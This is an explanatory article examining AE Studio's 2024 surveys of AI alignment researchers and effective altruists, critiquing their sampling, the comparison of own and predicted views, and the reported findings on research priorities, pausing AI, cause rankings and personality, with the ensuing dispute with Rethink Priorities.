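# AE Studio's 2024 surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists

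## How AE Studio designed and ran the surveys in early 2024

In early 2024 the software consultancy AE Studio surveyed about 125 AI alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. It asked them what they thought about their field and what they believed the rest of their community thought. It also asked many questions about their personality and moral values. AE Studio published the results on the forum LessWrong on 3 May 2024, in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

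Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, act as their designers and users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks, whether or not it makes them safer. Much of the worry in the alignment field is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, whose members are called EAs, that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some EAs are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermist causes include reducing risks of human extinction, including the risk from AI, so the alignment and EA communities overlap a good deal.

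Earlier surveys of AI safety researchers had asked for the probability of a catastrophe, except *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, which asked about tools and working habits. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) covered what would happen with AI, which research would help and what mistakes the field had made.

### The company and its "neglected approaches"

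AE Studio began in 2016 under Judd Rosenblatt, its chief executive. It pays for its research out of consulting profits, and for some years that research was on brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a machine. The company hoped these devices would one day make people capable enough to solve problems like alignment. By late 2023 it had about 150 staff and had decided that AI was moving too fast for this plan. On 18 December 2023 it announced that it would work on alignment directly by pursuing "neglected approaches", its name for plausible alignment ideas that few people work on.

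AE Studio illustrated the case for doing so with a simplified calculation. Suppose there are 100 unexplored ideas, each with an independent 1% chance of turning out to be crucial. The probability that none is crucial is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one is. With 1,000 ideas, the chance passes 99%. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. If each idea has a 0.01% chance instead, 100 ideas give a total chance of about 1%. The result also depends on independence, since ideas that rest on a shared mistake will fail together.

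The agenda listed ten candidate ideas, from reverse-engineering the brain's capacity for empathy to lobbying governments to fund alignment research. It also suggested finding neglected areas quantitatively, for instance by analysing a large body of alignment writing. The surveys started about six weeks later and fit that plan. AE Studio included the personality questions partly because it hoped they would help show which promising directions the field was overlooking.

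So the company had a stake in the answers. If alignment researchers doubt that current work will succeed, that is an argument for funding other approaches, such as AE Studio's. AE Studio was open about its enthusiasm for such work in the write-up, where it listed each main result next to its own view of the "implications". This stake doesn't give us reason to distrust the counts, but it is a good reason to consider the results separately from the implications.

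### Recruitment, payment and questions

Cameron Berg, a researcher at AE Studio, posted the call for alignment researchers on LessWrong on 2 February 2024. *Survey for EAs* (Cameron B, Judd R and Hodgeson, 2024) was the matching call for effective altruists, posted on 22 February on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In its May write-up, AE Studio wrongly dated the launch of both surveys to "last month", perhaps because the sentence was left over from a March draft. Each call linked to a Google Form, and nearly all the respondents came through these posts.

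AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent to a charity the respondent chose from a list. Respondents could also request a personal report comparing their scores with everyone else's. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had current grant funding, and effective altruists were eligible if they spent more than five hours a week working on a specific cause area.

The five-hour rule puzzled some EAs. One commenter on the EA Forum had pledged income to effective charities and volunteered a few hours a month, and was disappointed not to count as "actively involved". Berg replied that the company needed a clear cutoff for the donation, but still wanted such people's answers and would not discount or exclude them. AE Studio later described its EA respondents as "actively involved across 10+ cause areas", but that description may not fit all of them, since people below the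 cutoff could also take part.

The alignment survey was open in the same way. When a reader commenting on AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!* asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher, the company encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part and said the form would record such details.

On 9 March, with about $10,000 raised, AE Studio stopped donating for new responses but left the forms open. Berg said on 19 March that the project had spent its budget, that more responses were welcome, and that the forms would close when the analysis was done, probably within a week or two.

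Both questionnaires had nearly the same structure. Respondents first gave their demographics, role and involvement in the community. They then completed standard psychological scales for personality, moral values and traits such as risk-taking. In the last part, they rated statements about the field on a five-point Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and rated how promising they found various EA causes or alignment research directions. The alignment questionnaire also had three optional free-text questions, on what the field neglects, what the typical alignment researcher is like, and anything else worth sharing.

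*Survey for alignment researchers* (Berg, 2024) first gave an estimated completion time of 5 to 10 minutes, which the company later changed to 10 to 15. One respondent took 30 minutes, including the free-text questions, and another took 20.

AE Studio released the anonymised answers and its code, along with an online dashboard for filtering respondents and comparing groups. It called the project exploratory and asked others to replicate the main results under tighter conditions.

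### Who answered

Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the EAs were over 30. About 40% of the alignment sample had been in their field for two years or more, compared with roughly 65% of the EAs. About 18% of the alignment sample, or about 22 people, said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

Respondents who chose to name an employer came from 24 organisations. These included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, as well as training programmes such as MATS and small groups such as Formalizing Boundaries. An organisation was listed if even one respondent named it, so the list shows the range of employers but not how many respondents came from each. Google DeepMind, a large employer of alignment researchers, is absent, though its staff may have taken the survey without naming it.

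A LessWrong commenter who had started the alignment survey and given up on it doubted that its respondents were the people most readers would picture. The survey was long and full of compulsory questions that the commenter had no interest in answering, and AE Studio was a for-profit newcomer that few in the field knew. The commenter argued that people who finish such a survey will be those who put a low value on their time, and that they will be more junior and often not fully employed in alignment, with "leaders" who run small or informal organisations.

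AE Studio answered by citing the list of employers and saying that about 80% of the alignment sample was receiving funding for its work and about 75% had been doing the work for more than a year. The company added that $40 for 15 minutes is $160 an hour, roughly the rate of someone earning $330,000 a year, so even a well-paid researcher who planned to give to charity anyway had reason to take part.

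The funding figure is good evidence that respondents were employed in the field, but weaker evidence that they were senior. Taken together, the company's numbers show that about a quarter of the sample had a year's experience or less, another third or so had between one and two years, and only 40% had more. That is a junior group, although alignment research was a young field in 2024 and a perfect sample might also have looked fairly junior. Nobody can say how far the sample departs from the field, because the survey used an open link, with no list of invited people and therefore no response rate. The hourly rate shows that the survey was a fair bargain, but it doesn't show who accepted it.

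The money may even have drawn in some people at the edge of the field. One respondent wrote on the EA Forum that they had found the survey through the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers into alignment research. The camp's funding was in doubt at the time, and it was one of the charities on offer. The respondent was "strongly motivated" by the $40 but unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the alignment donations, more than any other organisation. AE Studio replied that the camp had publicly appealed for money, which could explain its popularity, and that only 7 of 124 participants had said they were involved with it. Seven people would have little effect on an average, but the 37 donations suggest that more participants than that were sympathetic to the camp. The same respondent noticed that support for pausing AI development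 differed between people who had published a paper and people who had not.

AE Studio used both full samples and reported that stricter filters did not change its key results. It defended treating the two groups as separate on the grounds that the EA survey was for people outside technical alignment work, and that the two samples gave sharply different answers when both surveys asked about involvement in alignment.

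The donation records allow a rough check on eligibility. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) puts the alignment donations at $3,720, or 93 people at $40 each. The EA donations add up to $6,560, or 164 people.

| | Alignment researchers | EAs |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 125 | about 250 |
| Donations | $3,720 | $6,560 |
| Respondents who earned a donation | 93 | 164 |
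| Share of the sample | about 74% | about 66% |

These counts are minimums because they leave out eligible people who answered after 9 March, whose responses earned no donation. For the alignment survey, the count is close to AE Studio's own figure of 80% of 125, or 100 funded researchers, and late answers could easily account for the difference of seven. Both numbers rely on what respondents said about themselves, so the match is less impressive than it looks. For the EA survey, about 86 people earned no donation, and the donation lists don't show how many of them answered late and how many worked five hours a week or less on their cause.

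The EA list also hints at who the respondents were. Of the 164 donations, 81 went to animal charities and funds, 56 to organisations working on global health and poverty, and 22 to the Long-Term Future Fund and two biosecurity programmes. People don't always give to the cause they rank highest, and respondents could only choose from the options on the form. Still, nearly half is a large share for animal causes, and it matters when interpreting how the same sample ranks the causes of effective altruism.

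### Comparing own views with predicted views

The surveys presented each statement about the respondents' field twice. Respondents first gave their own view ("I think X") and later predicted the community's view ("I think the community as a whole believes X"). AE Studio then compared the two distributions and, where they differed, concluded that the community had mispredicted its own views.

The company linked these gaps to the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. But most of the gaps it reported are examples of pluralistic ignorance, in which a group misjudges what most of its members believe. The typical respondent thought the community disagreed with views that the respondent and most of the sample held.

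The two errors can occur together, because false consensus concerns how people's predictions relate to their own views. To test for it, one would split the sample into people who agree with a statement and people who disagree, then check whether each group thinks its own view is more common than the other group thinks it is. Comparing the overall distribution of respondents' own views with the overall distribution of predictions cannot reveal this.

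There is a worse problem with the method, which is that a gap can appear when nobody has made a mistake. Take 100 people, of whom 55 "somewhat agree" with a statement and 45 "somewhat disagree". Suppose all of them know these numbers exactly. Now ask each one what "the community as a whole" believes. The form accepts a single answer, more people agree than disagree, and so all 100 may reasonably tick "somewhat agree". Score the answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and the means are:

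- own views: (55 × 4 + 45 × 2) / 100 = 3.1
- predicted views: (100 × 4) / 100 = 4.0

The gap is 0.9 points on a five-point scale, even though everyone was right about the community. It looks even larger on the scoring that AE Studio used to rank causes and research directions, which added up points from −2 to +2. If the same people were rating a cause "somewhat promising" or "somewhat unpromising", it would get 10 points from their own views and 100 from their predictions. A significance test would correctly show that the two sets of answers differ, but not whether anyone was wrong about the community.

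This is why the direction of a gap matters more than its size. If most people disagree with a statement and the typical prediction is "somewhat agree", the prediction is wrong even if "the community as a whole" means "most of the community". It is usually also wrong if the phrase means "the average member", because the average generally falls on the minority's side only when the minority feels much more strongly, as when 60 people somewhat disagree and 40 strongly agree. A gap deserves much less weight when the prediction is on the right side of the scale but too strong.

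The dispute about the sample also affects how to read the predictions, since even one on the wrong side may be accurate for the community if the sample was unusual. Respondents predicted the views of a whole community, but what AE Studio called the "ground truth" was the respondents' own views, from roughly 125 people in one survey and 250 in the other who answered a post. If senior researchers, for example, hold different views and mostly skipped the survey, the predictions could be accurate and the charts would look the same.

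AE Studio recognized part of this problem and suggested that a future survey let people predict the full distribution of answers. In the example above, all 100 people would then predict 55 and 45, and the gap would disappear. Anyone who predicted 80 and 20 would be clearly wrong. Asking people to predict their fellow respondents' answers, rather than those of "the community", would solve the rest of the problem.

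## What alignment researchers said about their field

Alignment researchers were good at predicting which kinds of research their community favours. AE Studio asked them to rate four broad categories, which it took from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, an index of the field that Gavin, an alignment researcher, compiled with others in 2023:

- "Understand existing models" includes evaluations ("evals"), which test how a trained model behaves, for instance whether it can do something dangerous. It also includes interpretability, which looks inside a model to find out what it is computing.
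- "Control the thing" means changing how a model behaves. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and some researchers alter the numbers inside a running model to steer what it writes.
- "Make AI solve it" means using AI to supervise or align other AI. AE Studio's example was superalignment, OpenAI's project to build an AI that could do alignment research.
- "Theory" is conceptual and mathematical work. One topic is corrigibility, the question of how to build an AI that would let people correct it or switch it off.

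Respondents rated work on understanding existing models as the most promising, followed by control, having AI solve alignment, and theory. Their predictions of how the group would rank these categories closely matched this order. This wasn't a very hard test, since researchers regularly see which papers are published and which jobs are advertised. But comparing rankings avoids a problem with comparing averages. If everyone predicts by choosing the majority's answer, the average prediction can be wrong, but the most popular category will still rank first.

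In a comment on the write-up, a representative of the training programme MATS said that its summer 2024 applicants and interested mentors had similar priorities, with understanding existing models first and theory last. This evidence is only partly independent, because the two groups probably overlap. Of the 93 alignment respondents who earned a donation, 26 chose to give it to MATS.

The biggest AI companies may have had different priorities from the respondents. Gavin wrote in 2023 that they seemed to be betting everything on scalable oversight, finding ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. This approach falls under "make AI solve it", the respondents' third choice.

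The categories are loose. Gavin warned that they overlap substantially and that readers probably wouldn't like them. A year later, *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* questioned its own scheme because so much of the best work fell under "miscellaneous". The 2025 edition's section on *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* groups training methods with some ways of making AI solve the problem. Because "theory" also covers a mix of work, respondents who gave it a low rating may have had quite different projects in mind.

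### Is the field on track?

The first result in AE Studio's write-up was that alignment researchers most often chose "somewhat disagree" in response to the statement that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI. Respondents also doubted that current research covers the space of plausible approaches well.

AE Studio showed both distributions as charts and described them in words, without percentages. It wrote that researchers "generally do not believe" that the field is on track. On the company's website, Berg and colleagues captioned the charts "125 alignment researchers don't think their field is poised to solve alignment", which reads as though all 125 agreed.

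Both phrases blur the difference between people who reject the claim that the field is on track and people who neither accept nor reject it. If 20 people in 100 agree with the claim, 30 choose the middle of a five-point scale and 50 disagree, then 80 "do not believe" the field is on track, but only 50 reject the claim. The most common answer doesn't necessarily show what most people think either, since with five options it can fall well short of a majority.

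Respondents may also have disagreed with the statement for different reasons. It combines a judgement about research with a deadline, so someone could think the research excellent but still disagree because they thought AGI was imminent. That probably isn't the main explanation, because most respondents did not expect AGI within five years. They may also have differed over what it would mean to "solve" alignment. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, still fears that AGI will leave too little time for that. Someone who agrees with Leike could deny that alignment will be solved before AGI without being very alarmed.

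On another, less gloomy item, respondents were more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they predicted their community would be. AE Studio ended its write-up on this finding, saying that researchers were hopeful, or "at the very least" not pessimistic, and encouraging them to keep going. A reader who looked at the same chart described the respondents as split. We can't learn much from the gap between respondents' own views and their predictions here, because when opinion is split nearly evenly, a gap can appear without anyone being wrong. The two items don't contradict each other, since someone can expect a lot of progress and still expect it to fall short.

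### What respondents thought the field neglects

The optional free-text question about what the field neglects comes closest to covering neglected approaches, but it is also the weakest part of the survey's method.

Because there were many answers and AE Studio admitted to having strong opinions on the subject, it asked a language model for an overview, which was about 60% as long as the write-up. The company then chose its four biggest takeaways, which it called "opinionated". Using a model for the overview was a reasonable precaution, but AE Studio's opinions could still have influenced its choice of takeaways. The bigger problem is that neither step produced counts. AE Studio reported "numerous" calls for one thing and "multiple" calls for another, which could mean five people or fifty. To its credit, it published the anonymised answers along with the model's overview, so anyone can sort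 and count them.

One theme was that respondents wanted more collaboration with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. In a later comment, AE Studio added neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. One respondent complained that computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature" dominate the field. Almost nobody offered a practical proposal for changing this. In the rated part of the survey, more than 55% agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, while the predictions were lukewarm.

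AE Studio also highlighted brain-like AGI, meaning AGI that would work on principles similar to the human brain's. Researchers in this area study questions such as how human social instincts arise and whether an AI could have something like them. Respondents described the area as neglected and as a promising way into the field for newcomers. AE Studio, whose own 2023 list of ideas began with the brain's capacity for empathy, was "excited" to see this.

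In other answers, respondents described the community as small, insular and too much under the influence of a few leading thinkers, with little agreement on strategy. They worried that it had no good way of correcting its mistakes and few objective measures of whether research was helping. Some thought vague standards for who counts as an alignment researcher let good communicators get ahead of people making real progress. AE Studio suggested that self-correction and measures of progress were neglected "meta-approaches" that deserved funding.

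Researchers who share these complaints could still hold very different views about what to research. Someone who thinks the field defers too much to a few people could conclude that it should do more theory or less. AE Studio also specifically asked respondents to name something neglected, which most researchers can do about their own field, whether or not it is in good shape.

### Does it follow that neglected approaches deserve more work?

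AE Studio concluded that the survey lends "additional credence" to pursuing neglected approaches. Spelled out, the argument needs something like this:

1. Current research probably won't solve alignment in time.
2. There are plausible approaches that few or no people are pursuing.
3. Extra effort would do more good on those approaches than anywhere else.

The "on track" item is relevant to the first claim, and the coverage item is relevant to the second. The survey doesn't address the third claim, which is the one that matters for deciding what to fund.

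One alternative is to put more people on existing agendas. Gavin estimated in 2023 that about 60 people worked on capability evaluations and perhaps 80 on the most ambitious kind of interpretability, compared with about 1,000 on training methods that nudge a model's output in the right direction. So the kinds of work that respondents liked best were tiny. Someone who thinks that the field is behind could quite sensibly want 1,400 people on them instead of 140. (Gavin suspected, with low confidence, that the ambitious kind of interpretability already had its share of people.)

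The coverage result does give AE Studio an advantage here, since hiring more people for the same agendas wouldn't fill the gaps between them. The size of that advantage depends on why the gaps exist. Some will be good ideas nobody has pursued yet, and others will be ideas many people have considered and found unpromising.

The other alternative is to slow down AI. Two weeks after the results came out, *Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong post, argued that preventing dangerous AI takes less research on AI and more research on how to stop people from building it. In the comments, a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI cited the survey, reading it as showing that researchers don't think they will solve alignment in time and that most support a pause so their work can catch up. The volunteer recommended joining PauseAI and writing to politicians. The survey never asked why people supported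 a pause, so the volunteer supplied that reason. But the inference is about as good as AE Studio's, because both took a finding that things are going badly and recommended a remedy they already favoured.

AE Studio's version has an extra difficulty because the respondents also rated research directions. AE Studio said that the neglected approaches it liked would probably all fall under theory, which came last. It may have conceded too much, since at least some of them belong under "control the thing", which respondents rated second. Gavin's index put "social-instinct AGI", the kind of brain-inspired work that AE Studio found so exciting, under that heading. The *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* first left it out, then restored it under the same heading after a researcher pointed out the omission.

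AE Studio replied that popularity doesn't show what will work. The ranking records what an "idiosyncratic set" of current researchers think, within the limits of Gavin's categories, and many respondents made the same point in their free-text answers. The company said it would be wrong to conclude that everyone should drop theory and take up interpretability. This is surely right, because researchers who believe their field is failing should not be very confident in the approaches they favour.

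AE Studio suspected that researchers prefer evals and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. It thought the field had settled on a "local optimum", a strategy better than similar ones but not the best overall. In support, it quoted the essayist Paul Graham at length on how prestige distorts what people want to work on. This may be true, but AE Studio didn't ask respondents why they preferred what they did. If prestige shapes their opinions of research directions, it might also shape their gloomy view of the field, which AE Studio accepts even though it doubts their judgment when they rate theory last.

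Respondents' pessimism may deserve more trust than their ranking of approaches, because it is often easier to see that a plan isn't working than to see which plan would. But the same argument could be used equally well to support a pause. The survey gives a reason to do something differently, and AE Studio's preferred change is one candidate. Asking respondents how they would spend the next ten million dollars would have told us a good deal more.

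### Capabilities research and AGI timelines

Some people in the field worry that alignment research can backfire by making AI more capable. AE Studio tested this with two statements, and later gave the shares in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post arguing that some safety methods could make AI systems more useful:

| Statement | Somewhat or strongly disagreed |
|---|---|
| Alignment research that might also advance capabilities should not be done | about 70% |
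| Advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals | about 65% |

The remaining 30% and 35% include people who chose the middle option, so the shares who agreed are smaller. Respondents predicted that the community would lean the other way, which makes this one of the survey's more convincing mispredictions, at least if the sample resembles the community.

AE Studio took the answers to mean that capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to add much to it. Respondents may have disagreed for that reason, but there are simpler ones. Nearly all useful research on AI has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so agreeing with the first statement would mean giving up most of the field. The second statement, read literally, is false if even one project can serve both goals. A researcher could reject both statements and still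 think that many alignment projects do more harm than good. Two respondents told AE Studio that they found these questions unclear.

More than 60% of the same sample supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. If about 70% rejected the first statement, at least 30% of respondents must have held both views (70 + 60 − 100 = 30), and the true figure is probably higher. These respondents seem to see the danger in the overall speed of AI development rather than in alignment researchers' contribution to it.

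AE Studio's headline was that researchers think AGI is more than five years away. The claim in the body of the write-up is weaker: most respondents did not "actively expect" AGI within five years, which from early 2024 means by early 2029. This majority may include people who chose the middle of the scale and hadn't ruled anything out. Even those who disagreed may not have thought AGI very unlikely. Somebody who puts the chance of AGI by 2029 at 40% doesn't expect it, but still has good reason to prepare for it. A question asking for a probability would have separated this person from someone who puts the chance at 2%.

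Respondents predicted that the community would expect AGI within five years, and AE Studio found a similar pattern for superintelligent AI. The company sensibly concluded that if most researchers are planning for a longer period, it may be worth funding some faster agendas in case AGI comes early. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the respondents were right about the date.

### Support for a pause

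AE Studio reported in one place that over 60% of the alignment researchers it surveyed agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", and in another that roughly two-thirds did.

A commenter on the EA Forum objected that the item asked about two policies, a full pause and a dramatic slowdown, but allowed only one answer. Someone might support a dramatic slowdown but consider a full pause unworkable or harmful. AE Studio replied that it wanted to know whether researchers consider the current pace of capabilities progress acceptable, and that combining the two policies made no difference for that purpose. It accepted that the item was too vague to measure support for a full pause.

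AE Studio's reply is right that agreement shows discontent with the pace of AI, since both halves of the statement imply that AI is moving too fast. But AE Studio gave the result the heading "Alignment researchers support a pause", a reading its own reply rules out. The statement also doesn't specify who would slow AI down. A researcher might welcome an agreement between companies and oppose a government ban, and AE Studio itself suggested a follow-up on how researchers would react to a government-enforced pause.

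The respondent who had come to the survey through AI Safety Camp found on the dashboard that about 55% of researchers with a published paper supported the statement, compared with about 75% of those without one. Since overall support was two-thirds, roughly four in ten of the sample, or about 50 people, must have published. With groups of that size, a 20-point gap is a little over two standard errors, which would not often happen by chance. But the respondent picked this question after browsing many, which makes finding such a gap by chance more likely.

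This matters because of the complaint that the sample was too junior. If established researchers are less supportive of slowing AI and the survey reached too few of them, the overall figure is too high for the field. Even if it is about ten points too high, the main finding would still hold, because 55% is a majority. But 55% of about 50 published researchers is a slim majority, and support among a different 50 could easily have been below half.

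The respondent asked which of the two groups the analysis should rely on. AE Studio said that both figures were interesting and that it had released the dashboard so nobody would have to choose.

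## What effective altruists said, and how the two groups differed

Effective altruists were much worse than alignment researchers at predicting what their own community favours. When AE Studio asked EAs how promising they found various causes, the highest ratings went to global health and development, animal welfare, and a category that combined effective giving with research on which causes matter most. Respondents predicted that the community would put AI risk and existential risk first. (Existential risks, or x-risks, are threats of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster.)

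Respondents gave AI risk a mean rating of 3.84 out of 5, where 4 means "somewhat promising", but their mean prediction of others' ratings was higher, at 4.43. According to AE Studio, most EAs found AI risk "somewhat promising" but overwhelmingly predicted "very promising", and they also predicted the wrong order of the causes. Respondents naming the most common answer when asked for a prediction therefore does not explain this gap well.

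AE Studio noticed that the predictions matched the movement's spending better than they matched its members' ratings. It suggested that major funders such as Open Philanthropy care more about existential risk than the typical EA does, and that respondents had mistaken the funders' priorities for everyone's. This is plausible, but respondents may not have been mistaken, since someone asked what "the community as a whole" believes could reasonably give extra weight to the people who run it.

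### Two statements about longtermism

AE Studio also asked about longtermism directly. In the comments on the EA Forum, Cameron Berg gave these approximate shares:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I have a positive view of EA's overall shift towards longtermist causes | 30% | 35% |
| Longtermist causes should be the primary focus of EA | 25% | 45% |

The write-up reports about 25% agreement with each statement. The difference hardly matters, because either way opinion on the shift was close to balanced, with a large group in the middle. AE Studio also said the community had predicted that more than 40% would agree with each statement. But the form never asked for a percentage, so the 40% must be the share of respondents who thought that the community agreed, which is a weaker result than a prediction of 40% agreement.

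The write-up's headline for all this was that EAs have "lukewarm views about longtermism".

### The dispute with Rethink Priorities

David Moss, who leads the survey department at Rethink Priorities, thought AE Studio had overstated its result. Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, a much larger survey of the movement, in which global poverty came slightly ahead of AI risk and animal welfare came well behind both. Despite the near-tie at the top, highly engaged EAs favoured longtermist causes, while less engaged EAs favoured causes that help people now.

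Berg replied that the samples differed. AE Studio had looked for people who spend more than five hours a week on a cause, whereas the EA Survey included many who were still choosing a cause or who mainly donated. Berg described AE Studio's sample as "almost entirely composed of highly engaged EAs".

The eligibility count doesn't establish this. The donations confirm only that at least 164 of about 250 respondents met the five-hour rule, and Berg had promised in the comments on the February call not to exclude people who didn't meet it.

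A bigger problem is that the claim makes AE Studio's result harder to explain. Moss looked separately at more than 500 employees of EA organisations and at 800 people doing direct work, and both groups put AI risk and biosecurity first. If AE Studio's respondents were just as engaged, they should have done the same.

EAs may have rated AI risk lower than predicted partly because AE Studio had a separate survey for many of the people most likely to rate it highly. The EA survey was meant for people outside technical alignment work, and a LessWrong commenter pointed out that separating the groups could tilt the results away from alignment. If all 125 alignment respondents were EAs and would have rated AI risk 5 out of 5, adding them to the EA sample would raise the mean from 3.84 to about 4.2, closing about two-thirds of the gap with the prediction. That assumption is generous, so the separation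 probably explains only part of the gap.

The sample also seems to have been unusually concerned about animal welfare. Nearly half of the EA donations went to animal charities and funds. Moss found AE Studio's animal welfare ratings oddly lopsided, since almost twice as many people chose the top rating as the next one down. Ratings in the EA Survey were much more evenly spread around the middle.

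The two surveys also asked different questions. The EA Survey asks how much EA should prioritise each cause, from no resources to top priority. AE Studio asked how "promising" each cause was, and respondents could rate every cause very promising. Moss added that the word might suggest something new and undeveloped, but admitted that this hardly fits global health, one of the movement's oldest causes. Berg agreed that the wording mattered and said that, for guiding action, the EA Survey's priority ratings deserved more weight than AE Studio's ratings of promise.

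Moss also wanted to separate people's views of longtermism, of longtermist causes, and of the movement's shift towards those causes. An EA might put AI risk first and still think the movement had handled the shift badly or shouldn't have a "primary focus" at all.

Berg countered that Rethink Priorities had recently found much the same thing as AE Studio, because dissatisfied EAs had complained about too much focus on AI and too little on animals and global health. Moss replied that the second complaint came from a group of 38 people, 8 of whom mentioned animals and 4 global poverty. Moss was right that these answers can't show how the whole movement ranks causes. They do show that a sizeable minority disliked the emphasis on AI, which neither side disputed.

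After this exchange, AE Studio changed the headline on the EA Forum to say that EAs "are not collectively aligned about longtermism", and limited the claim about causes to "the EAs we sampled". It didn't change the LessWrong copy, which still has the word "lukewarm". The new headline describes the answers better, but Moss had said that the word "lukewarm" wasn't the real issue, and the ranking of causes remained under the new headline.

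### What the EA Survey found before and after

Jamie Elsey and Moss (2024) published fuller results in *EA Survey* on 15 May, less than two weeks after AE Studio's write-up. About 3,000 people had rated causes in late 2022. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their top rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term ones. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%.

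They also reported on a smaller survey from December 2023 and January 2024, just before AE Studio's. On average, its respondents wanted 39% of resources to go to AI and other existential risks, 30% to global health and development, and 24% to animals.

The newest results come from the 2024 EA Survey. Sleegers and Moss (2024), in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, opened it on 9 December 2024 to anyone engaged with the movement, "however loosely". About 1,850 people rated the causes. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that AI risks and global health tied for first, with about 70% of respondents calling each a top or near-top priority. Animal welfare joined the leading group for the first time. Highly engaged respondents again rated AI risks higher, and global health lower, than less engaged respondents did.

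This favours Moss on the ranking of causes, although AE Studio's animal-friendly sample looks a little less strange now that animal welfare has risen. AE Studio's result holds up better on whether longtermism should come first. Highly engaged respondents in 2024 wanted to give 39% of resources to longtermist causes and 30% to near-term causes that help people. Ballan reports a further 26% for animals in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a 2026 summary for Rethink Priorities. On average, then, even highly engaged EAs wanted more than half of resources to go to near-term causes, including animals. Someone with those preferences could easily deny that longtermist causes should be the "primary focus".

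Views of longtermism itself are better described as divided than lukewarm. In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed that our impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, with relatively few people in the middle. Pedersen and Moss found the same split in 2024, with slightly lower average agreement.

One commenter on the Rethink Priorities report by Elsey and Moss reasonably argued that its measure of "engagement" mostly tracks working directly in EA, so equally committed people with careers in global health count as less engaged. Moss agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but said the pattern also appears with other measures, including whether someone has pledged to give to effective charities.

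Another commenter objected to calling AI risk a longtermist cause, since many people who work on it expect a disaster within years. An EA who is unenthusiastic about longtermism may therefore still be very worried about AI. The objection also applies to AE Studio, which acknowledged that its data couldn't show whether EAs saw AI as a near-term or a long-term danger.

### How much each community values intelligence

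Both groups overestimated how much their community values high intelligence, EAs by a factor of about 2.5. They underestimated how much it values a strong work ethic, people skills and the ability to collaborate. EAs made a similar mistake on a separate question about which skills are worth learning. They expected others to favour research and coding more, and communication less, than they actually did. They correctly predicted that expertise in an important problem would come first.

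AE Studio suggested that respondents consider intelligence necessary but not sufficient, and think everyone else considers it sufficient. It advised people who hire or fund in these communities to take note. The MATS representative who commented on the write-up said the programme's own interviews about what alignment organisations need broadly supported the importance of work ethic and "soft skills".

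The advice is sensible, but the factor of 2.5 is less reliable. If intelligence was only slightly more popular than the alternatives, most respondents could correctly predict that the community values it most, and their predictions would exaggerate its popularity. People may also have based their predictions on what the community rewards. Anyone can easily say on a form that they value people skills, but if jobs and grants still go to whoever seems cleverest, the predictions describe the community better than the "true" answers do.

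### Personality

AE Studio measured personality with the Big Five, a standard model that psychologists built by looking for patterns in how people describe themselves. It has five traits:

- openness: interest in new ideas and experiences
- conscientiousness: being organised and reliable
- extraversion: being outgoing and energetic
- agreeableness: being cooperative and sympathetic
- neuroticism: a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions

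EAs scored higher than alignment researchers on conscientiousness (t = 2.78, p = 0.006) and agreeableness (t = 3.07, p = 0.002). A t-value grows with the sample size, so it doesn't directly show how big a difference is. With samples of 250 and 125 people, the difference in agreeableness is about a third of a standard deviation (3.07 × √(1/250 + 1/125) ≈ 0.34). If you picked one EA and one alignment researcher at random, the EA would be more agreeable about 59% of the time.

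The EAs were older and included far more women, which probably explains some of that difference, since personality scores vary with age and gender. If women scored half a standard deviation above men on agreeableness, the different gender ratios alone would produce a gap of about 0.12. AE Studio speculated instead that EAs are more "people-oriented" and that their causes attract more industrious people.

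The comparisons with the general public are less reliable. AE Studio found that both groups scored higher than the public on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference on neuroticism. It wondered whether sensitivity to negative emotion draws people to these causes but also keeps them from bold work. Soon afterwards, Rethink Priorities published *EA Survey Personality Traits in the EA Community*, based on 2018 responses from about 1,500 EAs. Male EAs scored lower on neuroticism than the public norms for their age and gender. EAs' average extraversion was 3.74 on a seven-point scale, which is slightly introverted.

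Berg pointed out that six years separated the surveys. He also said that AE Studio had "only included" people who worked at least five hours a week on a cause, which doesn't match the February promise. Moss doubted that EAs had become more extraverted in six years, and found no consistent pattern when looking only at 2018 respondents who volunteered more than five hours a week.

They did find a good explanation for the gap in agreeableness. Rethink Priorities had asked people whether they were "critical, quarrelsome", which counts against agreeableness, but AE Studio had no such item. EAs tended to call themselves warm, but a significant number also called themselves quarrelsome. Berg wondered whether EAs had read "critical" as a sign of an open mind. Moss checked and found essentially no correlation between answers to that item and either of the openness items (−0.001).

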